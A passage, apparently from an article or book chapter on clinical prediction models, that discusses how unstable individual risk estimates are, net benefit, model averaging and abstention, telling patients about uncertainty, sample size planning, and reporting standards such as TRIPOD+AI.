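Riley and colleagues suggest a simpler rule: seek more information when the threshold splits a patient's distribution fairly evenly, for example 60% below and 40% above. They cite Fanconi and colleagues, who studied cancer patients starting chemotherapy and proposed seeking further information for anyone whose interval included the threshold. These rules identify patients whose decisions are in doubt, but they don't show whether an available test would resolve the doubt.

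### How a model can help a population despite unstable estimates

Net benefit adds up the results of many decisions, so a model can improve the total without giving any particular patient a dependable risk estimate. In the two-test example with a prevalence of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, each single-test model has a net benefit of 0.30, compared with zero for treating no one and less than zero for treating everyone. A hospital would therefore gain by adopting either model, even though the two place 18% of patients on opposite sides of the threshold. It would gain just as much by tossing a coin to choose the model for each patient.

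Barreñada and colleagues accept this reasoning. They think that a benefit to the population, such as better cost-effectiveness, is enough to justify decisions based on a model, and that unstable individual risks are no reason for general scepticism. They disagree less with Vickers and colleagues than the debate suggests, since Van Calster, Wynants and Steyerberg contributed to both papers.

They conclude that algorithms should "inform, not dictate" care, because the estimate describes a group and an equally useful model might recommend the opposite. The conversation between doctor and patient can still be personal if they discuss what the patient wants and what the model leaves out.

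One difficulty with this advice is that calculations of net benefit assume doctors follow the model, and the benefit could shrink if they often override it. Kattan, in *Technology and Medical Decision Making*, reports a comparison of 24 clinicians with a nomogram, a printed chart for calculating risk, in predicting bone scan results for men with prostate cancer. The clinicians' concordance, which is equivalent to the AUROC here, ranged from 0.47 to 0.75, while the nomogram's was 0.81. In another study, 17 urologists predicted the course of prostate cancer in ten patients. Their concordance was 0.55, compared with 0.67 for the nomogram, although they had more information about each patient than the nomogram used.

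These were small tests with written case descriptions, and they measured only ranking. A doctor who examines a patient may notice something that no description includes. Still, the tests are a good reason not to override a model on a general impression. A doctor has a better reason to override it if the patient's own threshold differs from the standard one, or if an important finding isn't among the model's predictors.

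### The objection that the choice of model is arbitrary

A woman whose hospital doesn't refer her could fairly complain that another hospital, using an equally good model, would have referred her. Kattan argues more generally that a model doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the alternatives. Without a model, her referral would depend on which doctor she saw, and the 24 clinicians differed widely in how well they predicted. This is a reason for hospitals not to go back to unaided judgement, but it doesn't explain why this model, rather than the other hospital's, should decide her care.

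Kattan also describes a man with prostate cancer whose chance of a good result five years after radiotherapy was 81% according to his risk group and 24% according to a nomogram. Kattan blames the difference on the crude risk groups, which put very different patients together. When one model is clearly better, the choice is not arbitrary and the hospital should use the better model. The objection applies to models that perform equally well.

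The harm from an arbitrary choice depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, treating the patients whose two tests disagree is only a small mistake, because their risk is 0.4. A hospital that uses only test A loses 0.018 in net benefit compared with using both tests, while its model gains 0.30. With a threshold of 0.1, the same hospital leaves 90 patients with a risk of 0.4 untreated. It loses 0.030, while its model gains only 0.020 over treating everyone.

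Strong disagreement between two good models about a patient can be more than a fairness problem, because one model may be using information that the other lacks. A hospital that can obtain both sets of predictors should combine them. If it can't, choosing one model in advance and using it for everyone at least stops doctors from picking whichever model supports the decision they prefer.

### Averaging models or declining to give an estimate

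A hospital with several good models can average their estimates. When the prevalence is 0.4 and a patient's two tests disagree, the average of 0.857 and 0.069 is 0.46, much closer to the correct 0.40 than either estimate. But at a prevalence of 0.02, the average of 0.155 and 0.002 is 0.08, four times the correct 0.02, and would lead to unnecessary treatment at a threshold of 0.05. Averaging also doesn't help patients who are positive on both tests. At a prevalence of 0.4, both models and their average give these patients a risk of 0.857, although the correct risk is 0.982. A single model with both predictors gives the correct risk in all these cases.

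Another option is abstention, which means giving no estimate when the uncertainty is too great. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a start, requiring an effective sample size of at least 10. This limit is lenient, because an estimated risk of 0.1 with an effective sample size of 10 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.47. The woman with the ovarian tumour, whose effective sample size is 14, would still get an estimate. The untuned random forest for heart attack patients, with a median effective sample size of 4, would give no estimate for more than half of them.

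The limit covers only estimation uncertainty, as Barreñada and colleagues acknowledge. With enough training patients, both single-test models would meet the limit and still give conflicting risks for the same patient. A model is also most likely to abstain for patients with unusual characteristics, who may already receive worse care. The doctor still has to decide what to do when the model abstains, so anyone who proposes abstention should say what happens next, such as another test or a specialist's opinion.

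Studies of abstention can make it look better than it is. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026), which concerns a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy, compared net benefit in the whole group with net benefit after excluding the patients with the most uncertain predictions. Uncertainty was highest at risks near 0.5, so excluding these patients leaves mostly those with clearly high or low risks, for whom decisions are easier. A fair comparison would keep the excluded patients in the calculation and count the outcomes of whatever care they received instead.

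### The dispute over telling patients

The online calculator for CRASH, the head injury model, shows an interval by default, while IMPACT, another model for the same injury, gives none. CRASH's estimate of 0.59 for the hypothetical 54-year-old, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693, is as uncertain as a rate observed in about 77 similar patients. Riley and colleagues point out that the risk is high across the whole interval. If the interval ran from 0.081 to 0.891, equivalent to only about three patients, they would question whether the model could guide the decision. The point estimate might be 0.59 in both cases, so a doctor who saw only that number couldn't tell how uncertain it was.

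Riley and colleagues want every model's uncertainty to be available, even if doctors act on a single number, partly because regulators and guideline committees need to know how strong the evidence behind a model is before they endorse it. Uncertainty can also reveal groups for whom a model works poorly. In Fanconi and colleagues' study, for example, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups, which point estimates alone would have hidden.

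They also argue that patients who ask how sure the doctor is should get an answer. Patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival and now wondered how reliable that figure was. Knowing the uncertainty might have changed the treatment, and this person considered it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about it. The same person accepted that some patients would not want to know, particularly if only one treatment was available. People who join such groups may be more interested in these details than most patients.

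Riley and colleagues cite a 2011 article by Kattan and a 2021 textbook by Gerds and Kattan as opposing telling patients how uncertain their risk is. The objection is that a risk already expresses uncertainty about the outcome, and adding uncertainty about the risk itself may complicate the conversation for no benefit. Gerds and Kattan think the main problem with confidence intervals for predicted probabilities is how people interpret them. Patients could easily take an interval from 0.2 to 0.4 to mean that their own outcome will fall somewhere in between, when they will either die or survive.

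Yet patients do get a range from a prostate cancer nomogram that Kattan published with Peter Scardino in the late 1990s. Under its instructions, the doctor quotes the predicted percentage plus or minus ten points, as a number of men out of 100. The margin is the same for everyone, so it shows that the prediction is approximate but not whose prediction is less certain.

The two sides disagree less about what to tell patients than about what to calculate. Riley and colleagues don't recommend showing every patient an interval, and cite concerns that it could increase anxiety and reduce trust. They also show that the same interval can mean different things to different people. Suppose two men each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old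 might worry about the upper limit of 0.10 and ask for more tests.

On the expected-utility argument, the younger man's worry would not justify a biopsy if his average risk was below his threshold. It could well justify another blood test, because a result that raised his risk above the threshold would change the decision. Knowing the interval therefore helps him ask for the blood test rather than the biopsy.

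### How patients respond to uncertainty

There is little evidence about how patients respond to intervals around a predicted risk. Specialists in risk communication recommend giving risks as a number out of 100 similar people, preferably with a picture, but Thomassen and colleagues note that this leaves out the prediction's uncertainty and that no guideline covers how, or whether, to add it. They cite research suggesting that confidence intervals have little effect on how patients perceive their risk. This somewhat eases the concern that an interval will distort the message, but an interval could still affect anxiety or trust without changing perceived risk.

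More studies have examined what happens when doctors express uncertainty in words, and their findings conflict. *Doubt is not a pleasant condition, but certainty is an absurd one* cites a study in which patients were more engaged and more satisfied when doctors made direct statements such as "I don't know". *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* cites another in which such statements reduced patients' confidence, while consulting a book or a colleague did no harm and sometimes increased trust.

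The review suggests that the difference may depend on what else the doctor does. In one study it cites, expressing uncertainty reduced satisfaction mainly when the doctor did nothing to help the patient manage it. This evidence comes from conversations and may not apply to numbers on a screen, but it supports telling patients about uncertainty together with a plan. The doctor of the woman with the ovarian tumour could say that about 15 in 100 women with similar results have cancer, that the figure could plausibly be as low as 5 or as high as 36, and that a referral makes sense because missing a cancer would be much worse than an unnecessary operation.

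## Reducing the spread and reporting what remains

Training on more patients reduces estimation uncertainty, simpler or better-specified modelling reduces part of model uncertainty, and standardising measurements and updating the model locally reduce applicability uncertainty. In the ovarian cancer study, increasing the training set from 400 to 10,000 patients hardly narrowed the overall range, because the algorithms, data definitions and hospitals still differed.

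### What the usual minimum sample size guarantees

The standard formulas for a minimum sample size have two main aims. The first is to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05, which takes only about 100 patients when 7% of them die, as in GUSTO-I. The second is to limit overfitting, which usually takes more:

n = P/[(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here P is the number of parameters the developers consider, S is the target calibration slope (usually 0.9), and R² is the Cox–Snell R², the share of the variation in outcomes that they expect the model to explain. For a heart attack model with seven parameters, Riley and Collins assumed an R² of 0.08. The formula gives 7/(0.1 × 0.0931), or 752 patients.

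In this sample, patients with an estimated risk of 0.4 had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6. Narrowing that range to 0.3 to 0.5 would take about 3,000 patients by the square-root rule. The type of penalty made almost no difference to the average MAPE, which was 0.019 with the lasso and 0.018 when the researchers fitted an ordinary regression and then shrank all its weights by the same factor.

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: the average risk, the distribution of risks in the population, the risks of subgroups and the risks of individuals. The minimum sample size covers only the first two. For the kidney injury model, the minimum is 511 patients, but Riley and colleagues calculate that at this size a patient with a risk of 0.2 would typically have an interval from about 0.1 to 0.4.

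Even the protection against overfitting holds only on average. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that a study of the recommended size can still have too low a chance of producing a model close to the target. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) calculated this chance for a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia. About 68% of these women have complications, and the minimum sample for the model's ten parameters is 456. In 1,000 simulated studies of this size, ordinary logistic regression had an average calibration slope of 0.89, almost exactly the target, but only 36% of the models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

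The formulas also assume that no predictor values are missing. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which 10% to 60% of patients lacked at least one value. At the minimum sample size, the average calibration slope often fell below 0.9. In some scenarios, matching a model built on complete data required twice as many patients.

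### Planning for precise individual risks

The foot ulcer and kidney injury examples come from a method that Riley and colleagues published in 2025 for calculating the uncertainty of individual risks before anyone collects data. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how much a dataset reveals about a model's parameters. In logistic regression, a patient with risk p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). The average contribution per patient is a matrix, I, with one row and one column for the intercept and for each predictor. If x is a row containing a 1 for the intercept and then the patient's predictor values, the variance of the patient's log-odds between models is

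s² = x I⁻¹ xᵀ/n

For a model without predictors, I is just π(1 − π), and s is the familiar standard error 1/√(nπ(1 − π)).

Developers need two things to use the formula: the distribution of the predictors, perhaps from a pilot study, and a plausible equation for the risk. In the foot ulcer example, both come from an existing model for people with diabetes:

log-odds = −3.81 + 1.11 × (loss of feeling) + 0.70 × (missing foot pulse) + 1.95 × (previous ulcer or amputation)

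Each predictor is 1 if the person has the problem and 0 otherwise. Someone whose only risk factor is a previous ulcer or amputation has log-odds of −1.86, which is a risk of 0.13. For this group, x I⁻¹ xᵀ is about 126. With the minimum sample of 453 people, s² is 126/453 = 0.28, and the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.30. To get an interval 0.15 wide, researchers must reduce s² to 0.103, which takes 1,224 people.

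Much of this precision comes from the equation itself. Only 2% of the people belong to this group, and if researchers estimated its risk from those people alone, the 126 would be about 430. The model's estimate is more precise because it also uses data from people with other risk factors to estimate the effect of previous ulcers. This works only if the effects add up the way the equation assumes.

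With 453 people, the widest interval is 0.28 to 0.70, for people with a risk of 0.49. The article attributes this width to a rare combination of two risk factors, but its equation gives a risk of 0.49 only when all three are present. These people's log-odds are less uncertain than those of the group with a risk of 0.13. Their interval is wider because uncertainty in the log-odds affects the risk p roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest near 0.5.

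The formula works only for logistic regression with fixed predictors. For other methods, Riley and colleagues' 2026 framework uses simulation instead. Developers generate many training sets from an assumed equation, run their whole planned procedure on each, and compare the resulting estimates with the true risks from that equation. They can also use the simulations to estimate the probability that a single study will produce an acceptable model.

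### What more patients would add to decisions

Collecting more data to make risks more precise is not always worth the cost. Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, calculate how much net benefit a model would gain, on average, from a given number of extra training patients. As in the EVPI calculation, they treat each bootstrap model in turn as the truth. They use that model to generate outcomes for new patients, refit the original model on the old and new patients together, and measure the improvement in net benefit.

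The analysis started with 1,000 GUSTO-I patients and a threshold of 1%, and scaled the results to the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year. Adding 1,000 training patients would be worth as much as correctly identifying 39 more of the people who will die. Adding 16,000 instead would be worth 82, and adding an unlimited number 89, so the first 1,000 added would provide almost half of the possible gain. The usual formulas give a recommended sample size of 2,013 for this model, and the gain was still rising steeply at that size. But even the maximum gain is equivalent to identifying only about one more death per 9,000 heart attacks, so a funder might reasonably spend the money on something else.

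Net benefit can also be close to its maximum while individual risks remain uncertain. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, with 456 women and a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression achieved 98% of the net benefit of the correct model, although the 95% range for a woman's risk was 0.25 wide on average. Treating everyone would achieve 88%, so the model captured only about four-fifths of the possible improvement over that policy.

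### Simpler models and fixed settings

Developers who can't recruit more patients can reduce the spread by considering fewer predictors. In the 752 heart attack patients, adding 20 noise variables raised the lasso's average MAPE from 0.019 to 0.029. The average was 0.038 when Riley and Collins forced all 27 predictors into an ordinary regression. Developers don't know which candidate predictors are noise, but they can use earlier research to choose a short list before looking at the outcomes.

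Limiting the depth of decision trees has a similar effect. The random forest's default settings put no limit on depth, and a patient with an estimated risk of 0.1 could have a bootstrap estimate anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Limiting the depth to three levels cut the average MAPE from 0.047 to 0.019.

When Riley and Collins let an algorithm choose the random forest's settings from the data, the risk estimates were less stable than with either fixed choice. Choosing the depth beforehand is therefore safer than tuning it, which includes trying several depths and keeping the most stable one.

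Splitting the data leaves fewer patients for training the model, which is why holding back 300 of the 752 for recalibration more than doubled the shallow forest's average MAPE. The 300 would also have included only about 21 deaths, too few for a precise recalibration. Developers can use the bootstrap to check performance without holding back any patients, and reserve separate test sets for patients from another hospital or a later period.

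### Averaging over refits

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains a model on each of many bootstrap samples and gives each patient the average of the estimates. A random forest does this with decision trees. If B models have estimates with the same variance v, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average is

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B]

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first, vρ, unchanged. In Miller and Blume's simulation, changing the seed of a two-layer neural network moved a typical patient's risk across a range of 0.14. Averaging networks trained with 25 different seeds would reduce that range to about 0.03. Drawing new samples of 500 patients moved the risk across a range of 0.49, and averaging would narrow that range much less because all 25 networks would be trained on the same sample.

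The spread among the models being averaged therefore differs from the spread of their average. To measure the spread of the average, developers have to repeat the whole procedure, including the averaging, in each new bootstrap sample.

Averaging also keeps any error that the models share. The pre-eclampsia simulation can reveal such errors because the true risks are known. The table gives results for training samples of 456 women. Its fifth column is the 95% range divided by 4.9, which would be the estimates' average distance from the true risk if they varied in a bell curve around it.

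| Model | AUROC | Mean 95% range | Average distance from the true risk | Distance expected from the range alone | Share of attainable net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 98% |
| Ridge regression | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 98% |
| Random forest, depth 3 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 93% |
| Random forest, depth 15 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 91% |
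| Gradient boosting, depth 15 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 86% |

For logistic regression, chance variation accounts for the whole error. The shallow forest has the narrowest range in the table, but its estimates are almost twice as far from the true risks as those of logistic regression. Chance variation alone would produce less than half of that distance. The forest's average calibration slope was 1.63, which means its estimates were too close to the average risk. Shallow trees can't separate the women finely enough, and averaging 100 of them doesn't help. A developer looking only at an instability plot would probably prefer this forest, so a calibration check on new patients is still necessary.

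Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, did worse than treating everyone. It also had by far the widest range, although researchers sometimes recommend boosting to make predictions more stable. The comparison favours regression, because the simulated outcomes came from a logistic equation and the tree-based methods had fixed settings. With real data, a forest might pick up patterns that a simple regression misses.

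### Measurement, several hospitals and local updating

A model trained on 100,000 patients at one hospital can still give the wrong risks at another that measures predictors differently. The first remedy is to define each predictor precisely and check that different examiners get the same value. Mansouri-Tehrani, Zamani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preoperative CT and inflammatory index–based risk scores for predicting short-term recurrence* for scores that predict whether pancreatic cancer will return within a year of surgery. Two radiologists read every CT scan independently, and their agreement on categorical findings (kappa) was 0.75 to 0.82. Both hospitals belonged to the same university network and used the same scanning protocol, so agreement could well be lower elsewhere.

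Training on data from several hospitals gives developers more patients and lets them measure how much the hospitals differ. But a pooled model applies the same equation to all of them. If women with the same predictor values have cancer more often at one hospital than at another, the pooled estimate will be too low at the first and too high at the second. Developers should therefore report calibration separately for each hospital.

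A hospital can then update the model with its own data. Safari and colleagues note that updating can range from changing the intercept to refitting the whole model. Changing the intercept requires estimating only one number, with a standard error in log-odds of about 1/√(n × the average of p(1 − p)). In the bell-curve example with an AUROC of 0.92 and a prevalence of 0.4, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.11, so 200 local patients would give a standard error of about 0.2.

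That is precise enough to correct most of a difference of 1.1, which would otherwise turn a risk of 0.05 into 0.14. But if the true difference is only 0.1, updating on 200 patients would probably make the estimates worse. Refitting all ten parameters of the ovarian cancer model on so few women would bring back much of the estimation uncertainty that a large original sample had removed.

A new intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. A hospital that measures tumour size differently may also need a new weight for that predictor, or a way to convert its measurements.

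### What developers should report

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for reporting prediction models, recommends that developers justify their sample size, and Riley and colleagues note that many studies don't. But a sample as large as the usual formulas require can still leave individual risks very uncertain. Reviewers judge a study's risk of bias with a companion tool, PROBAST, or its updated version, PROBAST+AI. Riley and Collins recommend that developers routinely publish instability plots, partly to help reviewers make this judgement.

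Developers should also list the modelling steps they repeated in each refit, because readers can't interpret the spread without knowing what it includes. For a logistic regression with fixed predictors, they can publish the variance matrix of the weights, which is I⁻¹/n in the notation above. Anyone can then calculate an interval for a new patient, although it will cover only estimation uncertainty.

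*Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* is a good example of reporting. Its model uses information from around the time of birth to estimate a child's risk of poor mental health at age seven. The developers had data on 6,021 children, 304 (5%) of whom had the outcome, and published instability plots for the risks, calibration and classification. The average MAPE was 0.008. For a child with an estimated risk of 0.2, the range was 0.10 to 0.30, which is entirely above the threshold of 0.08.

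However, that child is a favourable example. Of the 750 children at or above the threshold, 608 had a risk below 0.15, where a refitted model could more easily change the classification. The article also suggests that future research consider a threshold of 0.12, which falls inside the range from 0.10 to 0.30. The average MAPE of 0.008 is less impressive because it is a fifth of the median risk of 0.04.

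The model is also much more stable than it is accurate. Its AUROC was 0.66, and at the threshold of 0.08 it identified only 94 of the 304 children who later had poor mental health. The researchers left out 2,330 children with missing predictor values, and bootstrapping the remaining children can't show how much their exclusion affected the estimated risks.

The two pancreatic cancer scores have much higher AUROCs, 0.84 for patients who had surgery first and 0.81 for those who had other treatment before surgery. But Mansouri-Tehrani and colleagues developed them on only 57 and 36 patients, of whom 18 and 11 relapsed within a year. They set aside another 24 and 16 patients for testing, which was too few to confirm the results. The 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC ran from 0.66 to 0.95 and from 0.56 to 0.94.

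They did check the stability of their predictors by repeating the selection in 1,000 bootstrap samples. Every predictor in the final scores was selected in more than half of the samples. The weights were less reassuring. In the surgery-first score, a high ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell) increases the predicted risk of relapse, but its weight had the opposite sign in 34% of the bootstrap samples.

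The study's methods and results don't include a range, a MAPE or an instability plot for patients' risks. Selection frequencies can't replace these, because a predictor can be in every model and still have a very different weight in each. The cell ratio alone adds two points to the surgery-first score, which can move a patient from eight points, in the group where 42% relapsed, to ten points, in the group where 81% did.

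Thomassen and colleagues' rule for linear regression, which divides the number of patients by the number of parameters, gives a rough effective sample size for each score. Each score has five predictors and an intercept, so a typical patient's risk would be about as uncertain as a rate observed in ten similar patients for the first score and six for the second. The penalty in these models may make the risks somewhat more stable than this, but choosing the predictors from a long list makes them less stable. The researchers had already rebuilt the model 1,000 times, so applying those versions to each patient would have taken little extra work.

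### Questions to ask about a high AUROC

- How many patients had the event, and how many parameters did the developers consider, including those for predictors they later dropped?
- Did they plan the sample size for precise individual risks, or only for a precise average and limited overfitting?
- Did they repeat every step in each bootstrap sample, including predictor selection, tuning and filling in missing values?
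- Is there a plot of every patient's estimates, as well as an average MAPE?
- At a threshold that clinicians chose in advance, how many patients would get a different recommendation from a refitted model?
- How much do the risks change with another reasonable algorithm or set of predictors?
- Is the model well calibrated at hospitals that see similar patients and measure the predictors in the same way?
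- Does using the model have a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one?
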